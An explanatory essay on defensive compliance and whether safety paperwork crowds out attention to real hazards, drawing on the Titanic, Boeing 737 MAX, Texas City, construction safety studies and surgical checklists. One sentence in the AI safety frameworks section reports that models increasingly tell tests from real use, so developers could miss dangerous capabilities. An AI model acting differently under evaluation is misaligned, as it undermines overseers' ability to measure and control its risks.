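# Defensive Compliance: When Following Safety Rules Displaces Attention to Hazards

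## Compliance, risk judgment and how one can displace the other

Organizations that run ships, aircraft, oil rigs, banks or advanced AI systems usually have to show outsiders that they follow safety rules. Staff keep records, carry out prescribed checks and file signed reports. *Defensive compliance* means doing or documenting what a rule requires mainly to avoid blame or penalty, where this work goes beyond what reduces the hazard or is unrelated to reducing it. The worry is that such work can replace thinking about the danger. People who study accidents, banking and corporate law disagree about how common this is and whether the rules are to blame.

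Lifeboats on British liners illustrate the problem. In *Board of Trade's Administration*, its 1912 account of the rules behind the Titanic disaster, the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry recorded two ways of looking at the same hazard within one government department. In 1886, three officers of the Board of Trade asked what would happen to the people on a full emigrant steamer if she met with disaster. They worked out that a ship with 1,000 passengers and 200 crew had to carry boats for only 216 of them, and called such boats "quite inadequate". In November 1910, a member of the House of Commons asked the Board about the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship, which was to have only 14 lifeboats. The Board answered that she would also carry two ordinary boats, and that the total capacity of 9,752 cubic feet was more than the statutory rules required.

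Parliament changed the law after that, but the Board's new table of 1894 was based on tonnage, not the number of people aboard, and its top category was ships of "10,000 and upwards". The Titanic measured 46,328 tons. With an addition for emigrant ships, the rules required her to carry 9,625 cubic feet of boats and rafts, enough for 962 people at ten cubic feet each. She carried boats for 1,178, and 2,201 people were aboard. An official checking the requirement would have found more than 200 places to spare, even though the boats were more than 1,000 places short for the people aboard.

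### The functions and the terms

Many organizations give these two questions to different people. A *compliance function* is the staff who check that an organization follows its own policies and the laws and rules that apply to it. A *risk function* is the staff who judge what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, whether or not a rule covers it. Banks separate the two most formally. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), summarizes the international standard. An independent risk function under a chief risk officer looks for all material risks, including "emerging" ones, while a separate compliance function makes sure the bank follows laws, regulations and internal policies.

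Compliance and risk judgment also differ in what they count as a risk. In *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defined compliance risk as the risk of sanctions, financial loss or loss of reputation that a bank may suffer because it broke a rule. This definition covers harm to the bank, so a lawful product that ruins its buyers might carry very little compliance risk. The Committee evidently saw this gap, since it told banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as the letter and warned that a bank could damage its reputation without breaking any law. It also let banks place compliance staff inside the operational risk function, so one department may handle both compliance and operational risk.

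*Risk judgment* is a reasoned assessment of an actual hazard, including hazards no rule names. *Box-ticking* is completing a required step without the thought or check it was meant to produce. A ship inspector who counted sixteen lifeboats but never tested the launching gear would be ticking a box. Defensive compliance can involve a great deal of thought about one's own liability. For example, a shipping line might commission a long legal opinion on why sixteen lifeboats were enough.

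### How compliance work could crowd out judgment

*Crowding out* is the claim that compliance work causes a firm to give less attention, time or candor to actual hazards. The term does not apply to a firm that would have ignored the hazard anyway. At least three mechanisms could produce the effect, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way compliance can displace risk judgment is by taking up limited time and attention. An engineer who spends Thursday assembling evidence for an auditor can't spend it inspecting the pump. This applies only when the paperwork and the inspection are separate tasks. A checklist that requires the engineer to open the pump casing also takes time, but the engineer spends that time examining the hazard. If lack of time is the only problem, more staff or shorter forms should solve it.

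Extra staff would not reduce false reassurance, which arises when people take a completed document as evidence of safety. Even an accurate document can mislead in this way if it covers less than its reader assumes. The parliamentary answer about the Olympic was accurate, but it responded to a concern about too few boats by comparing the ship's boats with a scale from 1894, when the largest emigrant steamer afloat, the Lucania, measured under 13,000 tons.

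People also write and make decisions to avoid blame. A manager who expects a lawyer or an inspector to read the file has a reason to leave out a half-formed doubt. She may instead report everything, however trivial, so that nobody can accuse her of holding something back. Or she may follow a procedure that she thinks is wrong for the case, because few employers dismiss anyone for following procedure. In each case she is less candid, and researchers can test whether candor declines further as penalties rise, as it should if people are trying to avoid blame.

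The American sociologist Robert K. Merton set out the underlying idea in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large organization needs its officials to behave reliably, so it instils devotion to the rules, and it tends to instil more than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer builds a safety margin into a bridge. Officials then come to treat following the rules as an end in itself rather than a means, which Merton called displacement of goals. Such officials cope badly with cases that the rule-makers did not foresee. His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The American authorities held that Balchen could not have his citizenship papers because Byrd's expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though he had sailed on a ship flying the American flag.

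Merton's officials are mostly sincere. They are moved by pride in their craft and attachment to the rules, though he adds that pensions and promotion by seniority make them timid. Defensive compliance is more calculating. Merton also did not think that organizations would do better without rules, because he believed the same discipline that fails in unusual cases makes the organization efficient in general. He argued from the structure of offices and from anecdotes, without measuring anything, so his essay can explain how displacement would happen but cannot show how often it does.

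### Four explanations for a bad outcome beside a full file

When something goes badly wrong and the paperwork turns out to be complete, displacement is a tempting diagnosis. It has three rivals.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People followed the rule, and following it displaced judgment | Someone raised the hazard, or had the facts to see it, and colleagues replied by pointing to the requirement. Attention to the hazard fell as compliance work grew. Similar units with less of that work caught the same hazard. |
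| People faked or ignored the rule | Records disagree with the state of the equipment, with time stamps or with witnesses. Signatures stand for checks that nobody made. |
| There was no rule | Staff met every requirement, and none of the requirements dealt with the hazard. Places that had such a rule fared better. |
| The rule was sound and the outcome was bad luck | Independent experts, given only what people knew beforehand, would have decided the same way. Over many cases the rule has a good record, with losses about as frequent as its designers expected. |

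The choice matters in practice because cutting paperwork might help in the first case and would probably do harm in the second. Displacement is also the hardest of the four to establish, since it depends on what people would have noticed if they had been doing something else. People's own accounts are weak evidence of this. Merton thought that officials seldom fully realize how following the rules has changed them, and after an accident everyone has a motive to remember having worried.

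Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, attributed the Titanic disaster to bad luck and maintained that it was too extraordinary to teach any lessons, according to *The Titanic Inquiry* (*West Coast Times*, 1912). His successor testified that the ship should have had at least 26 boats. Chalmers told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that he had left the lifeboat table unchanged because Atlantic travel had a clean record, newer ships were stronger, wireless had arrived, crews could not rapidly handle more than about sixteen boats, and owners were voluntarily exceeding the table's requirements. The inquiry found "much force" in these reasons but rejected them because provision made for ships of 10,000 tons could not have remained sufficient for ships of 45,000 tons, as some owners had recognized.

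This is therefore mainly a case of a missing rule. It is a poor example of displaced judgment, because Chalmers had thought about the hazard for years and his judgment kept the rule from being expanded. It is harder to say whether the rule dulled the owners' attention. Alexander Carlisle, who had worked for the ship's builders, testified that he had shown the White Star Company plans for more boats and that the company decided the number. But the newspaper report *Insufficient Boats* noted that he had also signed an advisory report recommending fewer boats than the Titanic carried, and in the *Limitation of Liability Hearings* he denied having formed any conclusion about how many the ship should carry. His testimony is too mixed to be strong evidence.

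The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software called MCAS, acting on false data from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a draft review in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found gaps in what Boeing had told it about the software but no "noncompliances". The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe" (Fortune, 2020).

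The emails that the committee collected show engineers discussing the hazard, which is evidence against displacement even though the case resembles it. One engineer asked in December 2015 whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another assured colleagues in June 2016 that the software would shut down at once if the data were faulty. It did not do so on either accident flight. Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered the failure and concluded that crews could manage it. This evidence suggests that people used their judgment and got it wrong. Other findings in the same report support the rival explanations, which can also be true of the same disaster. Boeing's certification plans did not describe the later expansion of the software, which looks like a requirement not properly followed. The certification process also did not require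 an assessment of the whole system's risk, which is a missing rule.

### Safety cases and AI safety frameworks

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a liner, the main claim might be that everyone aboard can survive if the ship sinks in moderate weather. The number of boats would support only part of that claim. The author would also have to show that the crew can launch the boats in time, that there are enough people to handle them, and that the accident itself will not put half the boats out of use. A House of Commons committee listed all three difficulties in 1887. Writing a safety case therefore requires the operator to state the hazard, whereas following a table of required boats does not. But people can also write a safety case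 just to have one; the Royal Air Force had a completed safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that it lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. A framework usually starts with a plausible way a model could contribute to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, tests its models against it, and promises specific protections against theft and misuse if a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Developers write these rules for themselves, and most of the arrangement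 is voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report*. California law, however, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A test result below the threshold is informative only to the extent that the test captures the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

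### Three views and where they part

Writers on compliance fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that paperwork displaces attention to hazards. The second holds that rules and checklists protect people better than unaided judgment does, and tends to blame a missing or ignored rule for disasters that others blame on bureaucracy. The third holds that companies build compliance programs to satisfy courts and regulators, and that the result is often *cosmetic compliance*, a program that signals good conduct to outsiders without changing how people inside the company behave. Such a program does not necessarily distract anyone from hazards.

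More reporting may leave investigators with less useful information, though this is disputed. If bank staff report every odd transaction to protect themselves, investigators may have more trouble finding the ones that matter. But if investigators can sort reports with little effort, the extra reports do little damage and may even contain something useful. It is also hard to tell whether compliance programs change conduct at all, because a firm with an elaborate program may have behaved well to begin with, or may have built the program after the authorities caught it breaking the rules.

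People also disagree about whether safety rules should set specific requirements or general duties. Anyone can check a ship against a table of required lifeboats, but the table becomes outdated as ships get larger. The 1887 committee wanted the law to require whatever boats and apparatus would "best provide for the safety of all on board" in moderate weather. That duty would have covered larger ships without being rewritten, but it would have led to continual disputes about whether a given owner had met it.

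Discretion to depart from a fixed commitment lets people respond to a hazard that nobody foresaw, but it also lets them talk themselves out of acting when action is expensive. Chalmers advised the Board of Trade on the lifeboat scale for fifteen years, and it still went no higher than 10,000 tons when he retired in August 1911. By then the Board's principal ship surveyor had drafted a scale with places for everyone who would be aboard the Titanic, though he also proposed a reduction for ships with good watertight compartments that would have cut the number of places to 1,750.

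## The view that paperwork displaces attention to hazards

On a building site where serious injuries are rare, a year without one may mean that the crews controlled their hazards or only that they were lucky. A safety manager can count training sessions, signed forms and completed audits, but not the accidents that were prevented. Writers who think that paperwork displaces attention to hazards argue that organizations have come to mistake those counts for evidence that hazards are under control.

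### Safety work and the safety of work

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019). Rae and Provan use *safety work* to mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as inductions, risk assessments and audits, and *the safety of work* to mean the prevention of injury. A roofing firm does safety work when it runs a course on falls, and the safety of work improves if fewer roofers fall.

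A hostile blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, as when a director opens a meeting with a story about an injury. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, and administrative safety work sets and follows rules. Physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by adding a guardrail. A guardrail acts on the hazard directly, whereas a speech, a certificate or a rule prevents an injury only if it changes what somebody does. A contractor can therefore add inductions and audits while leaving a trench unshored.

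Full-time safety staff seem to spend little of their time on physical hazards. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that their organizations made physical safety work difficult. Many could not state an objective for their tasks. The findings do not show whether anyone was hurt as a result.

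Rae and Provan call safety work primarily a performance, but they think organizations need to perform it. A firm that stopped could not convince its clients and regulators that it was doing enough, and they would not let it operate. The danger is that the firm also convinces itself. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people when the facts do not justify it. Charles Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about "paper safety" in his review of the Nimrod loss.

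### How procedures pile up

In 2018 Rae and Provan, with David Weber and Sidney Dekker, gave the name *safety clutter* to procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. They identified three mechanisms that produce it, which Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarize in *Safety clutter* (2026), a study of construction. Duplication means doing several things that serve the same function. Generalization means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense. Over-specification means adding detail to a simple precaution until it becomes a burden.

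Rae gave examples of all of these in an interview, *How to reduce safety clutter*, on the podcast Safety Labs by Slice. One subcontractor's worker had to sit through five inductions before he could start. The client and the contractor each had a generic induction and a project-specific one, and the site had its own. Each company had auditors to satisfy, so neither could rely on the other's inductions. Rae had also heard of a manager who needed to confirm that a site followed all ten of the company's "golden rules". One rule covered working at height, but nobody there was doing that, so he asked someone to put up a ladder. Rae's example of over-specification was a vehicle check that requires the driver of an electric car to confirm that the fuel cap is on.

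The people in these stories mostly behave sensibly, given what their employers ask of them. The clutter persists because adding a procedure is much easier than removing one. Rae became interested in the subject when a general manager for safety complained to him about a form that workers filled in before each task. The manager could have introduced the form on a whim, but to withdraw it he would have needed the board's approval and evidence that it did not work, although nobody had asked for evidence that it did. Accident investigations and audits also lead to more procedures, because an investigator who recommends nothing looks idle and an auditor does not ask a firm to comply with less. Rae knows of one exception, the Hidden report on the Clapham Junction rail accident, which listed the accumulation of railway rules among the causes.

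Fear of blame also makes checks accumulate. A manager who abolishes a check will have to explain that decision if someone later dies, but hardly anyone will ask her to account for the hours spent on a useless check.

The most direct way clutter could cause harm is by taking up those hours. Rae describes supervisors who leave the shop floor at midday and spend the afternoon preparing paperwork for the next day, and he blames clutter for some of the poor supervision that people complain about after accidents. But he told Safety Labs by Slice that harm is the part of the theory for which he and his colleagues have the "least evidence". They know that clutter annoys people, but it is harder to show that it injures them, and an experiment to show this might be unethical.

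### Michael Power on audit and blame

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, had already suggested why organizations produce so much evidence about themselves. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. An outside auditor can seldom judge whether a surgeon operates well, but she can check whether the hospital has a system for reviewing operations and whether staff have signed the records. The hospital therefore builds a system that she can check.

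Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In the first, which he called decoupling, staff keep the audited system apart from the real work. A small office deals with the auditor while everyone else carries on as before, which wastes money but does not necessarily distract anyone. In the second, which he called colonization, the auditor's measures change the work itself, so that people neglect useful things that leave no record. Critics are describing colonization when they complain that what can be audited drives out what matters. For example, a ward nurse who stops chatting with patients because the chart has no box for it may miss a remark that would have alerted her to a problem. Power observed that when an audited organization fails anyway, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

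In his 2004 pamphlet *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power distinguished the primary risks that experts are trained to handle, such as infection or structural collapse, from the secondary risk of damage to their own or their employer's reputation if things go badly. He argued that as institutions held experts more closely to account, experts put more effort into the secondary risk. To avoid blame, an engineer asked whether a bridge is sound may hedge her opinion so heavily that nobody can use it. The Basel Committee's definition of compliance risk similarly counts only harm to the bank. Power wanted institutions to tolerate honest judgments that turn out to be mistaken.

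He reasoned from the history of accounting, government policy and corporate practice, and did not count accidents. Like Merton, he could not show how often the process he described occurs. Testing for that process requires a particular piece of paperwork and a way to observe the work with and without it.

### A card before every job

The best-studied example is a card, often called a "Take 5", that workers in construction, mining and energy fill in before starting a task. Pilbara Ports' *Take Five Personal Risk Assessment* is typical. It opens with eight statements for the worker to mark yes or no, including "I am fully focused on the task" and "I have the correct PPE [personal protective equipment] for the task". Anyone who answers no must stop and speak to a supervisor. A section for identifying hazards follows. The opening statements are weak because a distracted worker is unlikely to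 notice that he is distracted, and a worker who doesn't know that a job needs special equipment will mark yes.

In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) tentatively traced such cards to a scheme that the safety engineer Neil George developed for mines in Quebec after 1948. George's cards were for supervisors, who visited each pair of miners, checked the workplace and discussed a safety topic with them. Other firms simply urged workers to pause and look around before a dangerous job. In the 1980s and 1990s, as companies began to want auditable records of safe behavior, the pause became a form that workers completed alone. If this account is right, this change is a small example of what Power described.

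The researchers then tested removing the cards on an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers, 30 to 40 of them on site each day. After a three-month baseline, site managers enforced the cards, made them optional, banned them and made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day during enforcement, close to the agreed three each. They completed about nine a day in the first optional phase and eleven in the second. Throughout, a researcher watched the work, talked with crews and recorded signs of what the team called heedfulness, such as testing equipment or discussing how to do a job.

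Few workers used the card as its designers intended. Most filled it in before they reached the place of work, often several at a time, and the researcher found cards in the canteen bearing future dates. Sometimes one person completed the cards for a whole group while the others worked. Workers skipped some of the precautions they listed and took others that they had left off the card. One offered to fill in a card blind. The researcher never saw a crew change its plans during or just after completing a card, though crews did change plans for other reasons, such as seeing the site and realizing that they needed a different tool. Workers did describe one situation in which people altered a site to match the card, after an accident and before the investigators looked at it.

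This is strong evidence of box-ticking, and some of it is also evidence of defensive compliance. During the ban, one crew filled in cards against instructions because the job was risky and new to them, and they wanted to "cover their ass". The same crew later had heavy pipes fall from a crane, and site management told them to fill in a card afterwards. When managers on a related trial cut back written permits, they urged workers to put more into their Take 5 cards. Removing one form did not remove the fear of blame, and people used the remaining paperwork to protect themselves.

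The trial gives much less support to the claim that paperwork crowds out attention to hazards. Heedfulness neither rose nor fell when managers enforced the cards, and Havinga, Shire and Rae conclude that the cards probably had no effect on it. The hundred cards a day took time and irritated people but did not make them visibly less careful. However, the measure was coarse. Its top category was "more than 50 times", so a behavior that rose from 60 sightings to 200 would have registered as no change. Only two of the published markers come under "environment", and one of those is discussing the weather. The researchers did not measure accidents, and a single site with 80 workers would have had too few to compare. They also could not test whether the cards teach novices anything over a longer period.

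Rae had hoped that such evidence would persuade companies to drop activities that did not work. He told Safety Labs by Slice that the companies that worked hard to support his group's trials still use the activities, which is discouraging for anyone who sees cutting such activities as the remedy.

### Supermarkets that dropped their own rules

*The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) describes an earlier trial by the same Griffith laboratory that did look at injuries. It ran for 12 months in 30 Queensland supermarkets. Ten stores kept head office's safety system. Ten dropped every safety rule and procedure that state or federal law did not require. Another ten did the same and also sent their managers to three workshops on running safety locally. Of the 20 stores free to stop completing the monthly "safety pack" of checklists and activities, 19 did.

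Some of what Oberg heard in the stores matches what the displacement view predicts. Staff commonly said, "I just follow the rules and do what I'm told." Most managers who no longer had to chase signatures said they spent more time talking with their teams about safety, and their staff rated them as more active in dealing with hazards. Staff in the stores with workshops also felt significantly more in control of safety than those in the other two groups. The workshops probably account for this gain, since the stores that only dropped the rules did not show it.

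Oberg compared the company's accident and incident records from the trial year with those from the year before, and reported a significant reduction associated with the change. This is the closest these studies come to measuring an effect on accidents, but the reduction is hard to attribute to removing the paperwork. Managers in the trial stores believed that head office now handled their requests for repairs and equipment faster. One store piloted new box cutters after identifying the old ones as a significant hazard, and better knives would prevent cuts with or without the checklists. The three groups of stores were also largely in separate clusters of suburbs, which is unlikely under random assignment, and everyone knew which group they were in. Oberg cautions that incident data depend on how reliably people report, and a store that has just won its independence from head office may be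 less inclined to report small injuries. The legally required rules stayed in force everywhere, so the trial tested only the company's additions to them.

### Whether dislike of paperwork shows that it is useless

Most of the other evidence is testimony. Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long focus groups with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. A supervisor told him that one crew had heard the same heat warning in three meetings in one day, all for one task. An electrician said he did a lot of paper rather than focusing on his actual work. Outside construction, Fisher and Chung (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, interviewed British train drivers about how they judge hazards and what they do when management's directives contradict their expertise. Such interviews can establish that people experience a conflict between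 the paperwork and the job, but not who would have been hurt without the paperwork. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that a causal link between clutter and serious injuries still needs more evidence.

A worker can find a check tedious and still be safer for doing it. If a check prevents one accident in every ten thousand jobs, almost no one who does it will see it prevent one. Workers who used the Take 5 cards tended to say the cards were useful for other people. Experienced workers recommended them for novices, and people on ordinary jobs recommended them for dangerous ones, but people doing the dangerous jobs did not find them helpful. Havinga, Shire and Rae take this as a sign that the cards help nobody. But the same pattern would appear if the cards worked and people overrated their own alertness.

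Many frontline workers do not condemn all the paperwork. A lead welder told Raheemy and colleagues that he was not calling the safety activities useless, only that people could do them more efficiently. The researchers therefore treat clutter as a feature of how an activity is run. They separate waste that better design or timing could fix from waste caused by wrong or outdated requirements. They did not try to judge whether any of the activities prevent injuries.

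The better reply to the objection is based on how people use the documents. Rae says that when his group checks who reads a company's safety management manual, the readers are almost entirely safety staff preparing for an audit. A manual that crews never open cannot guide them directly, whatever they think of it, and a card dated next Tuesday cannot have helped anyone plan today's lift. A record of which valves the day shift closed might pass the same test, because the night shift needs that information even if the day shift hated writing it down.

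## The view that rules and checklists protect better than judgment

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 contract workers and injured about 170 other people. Many of them were working in and around temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum that released the flammable vapor. BP's siting rule called for 350 feet, but a team at the refinery had done a risk assessment and concluded that the trailers could go closer. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, uses the case to argue that people at work need rules more than they need freedom to assess risks for themselves.

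### What a fixed distance prevents

Hopkins (2011), in *Risk-management and rule-compliance*, argues that risk management, which asks people to reduce risks to an acceptable level, gives very little guidance to what he calls end-point decision-makers, the people who have to act. A train driver stops at a red signal without estimating the chance that another train is ahead, because somebody else has already analyzed the risk and turned the answer into a rule. Hopkins thinks organizations should do the same with decisions about design and investment, though he accepts that this is more controversial.

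The argument is strongest when safety costs money. A risk assessment depends on estimates that outsiders can hardly check, such as the probability of an explosion or the strength of a trailer wall. A manager who wants trailers close to the work can revise those estimates, perhaps sincerely, until the risk looks acceptable. *Consequence-Based Decision Making in a Risk-Based Regulated Regime* (Glavan and Palaneeswaran, 2015) reports that the Texas City team began with the proposed location and then worked out the risk, which Hopkins thinks invites confirmation bias. The team members did not understand the method for siting buildings, and they misjudged how a vapor cloud explodes among closely packed equipment. If the rule sets a fixed distance, an inspector can check it with only a tape measure, and a worker can object to a trailer without having to argue about probabilities.

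BP's safety experts were in a poor position to object. *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, a 2018 blog post, quotes Hopkins as saying that they had little power and answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. BP changed this only after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

Texas City looks mainly like a case of people setting aside a rule. Critics of paperwork could also cite it, since the risk assessment was a completed document that gave false reassurance. Hopkins would have removed the team's discretion to override the distance rule, whereas the critics would presumably have wanted a better discussion of a possible blast.

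The rule may also have been too weak. Glavan and Palaneeswaran report that blast modeling after the accident predicted badly deformed walls and roofs, with debris inside, even at 340 feet. The occupants would presumably have fared better there than at 121 feet, but a trailer that met BP's rule would not have been safe. Firm requirements also have to be enforced. The drum vented into the open air because nobody had ever connected it to a flare, which would have burned off the vapor. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cited the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, for this. Amoco began a project to fix the problem but then decided not to fund the work.

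Accident reports often describe broken rules. *Labour inspection and its impact* (2013) notes that five of the seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl disaster departed from written procedures. Such counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators compare what people did with the manual but rarely count how often people departed from it on days when nothing happened.

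Hopkins calls rules a complement to risk assessment, not a replacement for it, and he has praised the British and Norwegian systems in which operators must submit a safety case. He adds that these systems need regulators as capable as the industry's best experts, since a weak regulator cannot tell a sound assessment from one that has been manipulated.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists came to distrust expert discretion for a different reason. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would fail. The formulas combined a few facts in the same way every time, and in nearly all the studies they were at least as accurate as the experts.

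Later reviews confirmed the pattern and showed that the advantage is usually modest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) put the formulas' advantage at 13% in the most rigorous studies of mental health practitioners. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice in practice, because it costs little to use and anyone can check how it reached its answer.

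Experts do worse than rules partly because they are inconsistent. A psychiatrist may weigh the same file differently on different days, or give too much weight to one vivid detail. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to rules when they also had information from an interview, which most would have expected to help.

Meehl knew that a formula could miss something obvious. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and a colleague knows that the professor broke his leg this morning. The colleague should overrule the formula. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula find such exceptions too often. The team at Texas City, for example, believed that its site justified an exception.

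A formula also needs records of many similar cases with known outcomes. The results must arrive soon enough to correct mistakes, and the hazard must stay much the same. Parole boards meet these conditions fairly well. Refineries meet them less well, because vapor cloud explosions are rare and each plant has a different layout. Money launderers change their methods when they learn what banks look for. The software that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had no accident record when the FAA certified the plane, and companies that write fixed commitments for AI models not yet built also have little past experience to use.

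Judgment has no proven advantage in those cases. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about experts, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition also requires a regular environment and long practice with rapid feedback. An engineer who has never seen a vapor cloud explode has no trained intuition about one. The research on prediction therefore favors neither rules nor judgment for rare hazards. Hopkins's argument does not depend on rules predicting better, because he values a fixed distance for its resistance to pressure, whether or not it is the most accurate answer. Such a rule is a judgment that somebody made earlier, with less to gain from a particular result. It helps only if that person knew enough. The officials who ended the lifeboat scale at 10,000 tons, for example, did not foresee a ship the size of the Titanic.

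### Nineteen checks in the operating room

Surgery meets the conditions better than almost any other dangerous work. Hospitals perform surgery every day, most complications appear within weeks, and the same hazards recur, such as operating on the wrong side, forgetting an antibiotic, or leaving a sponge inside the patient.

An early success was in intensive care, where the American physician Peter Pronovost used a checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. The mean rate of bloodstream infection fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, so the list gave them the kind of clear basis for acting that Hopkins wants workers to have.

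Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) then tested a World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. The checklist's 19 items require the team to stop and talk before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In eight hospitals in eight countries, the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after they introduced the checklist, and the rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study had no control group of hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time might have contributed to these declines, as might the staff's knowledge that they were being studied.

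Ontario provided a much larger test. The province announced that from July 2010 it would publish each hospital's use of a surgical checklist, and every hospital adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

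The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario even though the change was not statistically significant. The estimate was compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the drop was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the Ontario data do rule out a benefit as large as the one in the 2009 study, in which deaths fell by nearly half.

### Why both results can be right

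The most likely explanation is that Ontario's hospitals recorded the checklist as completed more consistently than they used it. They reported their own compliance, typically through a coordinator who noted whether the team had completed the list. Because the government published each hospital's score, hospitals had a reason to report compliance even when teams had not used the checklist properly. The provincial figure was 92% in the first three months of reporting and never fell below 98% afterwards. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures.

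Studies based on direct observation of operations support him. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checks every time. No team carried out every item. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* also used observers, and found that teams did not fully comply with the checklists and that compliance varied between surgical specialties.

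Urbach and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that poor adherence hid a benefit. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower among patients whose checklist was completed and no lower among the others. That drop is too large for the checklist alone to have caused. A team rushing to save a bleeding patient may not finish the form, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably sicker.

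Other differences may matter as much. Ontario did not require team training before public reporting began, though nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational program. About 61% of its operations were day surgery and a fifth were on the eye, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Yet deaths did not fall significantly among inpatients or emergency patients either. The original benefit may also have been inflated, because people often perform better when they know someone is watching, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Longwoods, a Canadian health-policy publisher, published critics' objections to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. One of the critics had travelled across the country helping hospitals adopt the checklist.

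Urbach and colleagues pointed out that no randomized trial had shown that the checklist worked. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) soon reported a trial that did. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that specialties still waiting for it served as a comparison. The checklist reduced complications from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

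South Carolina tried a voluntary surgical checklist program with training. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, reported that deaths within 30 days fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the program, while the rate at the other 44 hospitals hardly changed. Hospitals that complete a voluntary program are probably already more committed to safety, so the checklist may not explain the whole decline.

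Reviews of the wider literature are less encouraging. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies. One of them, of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies up to 2021, none of which was a randomized trial. The checklist probably reduces complications when a team actually works through it. Its effect on deaths is less certain and probably smaller than the first study suggested.

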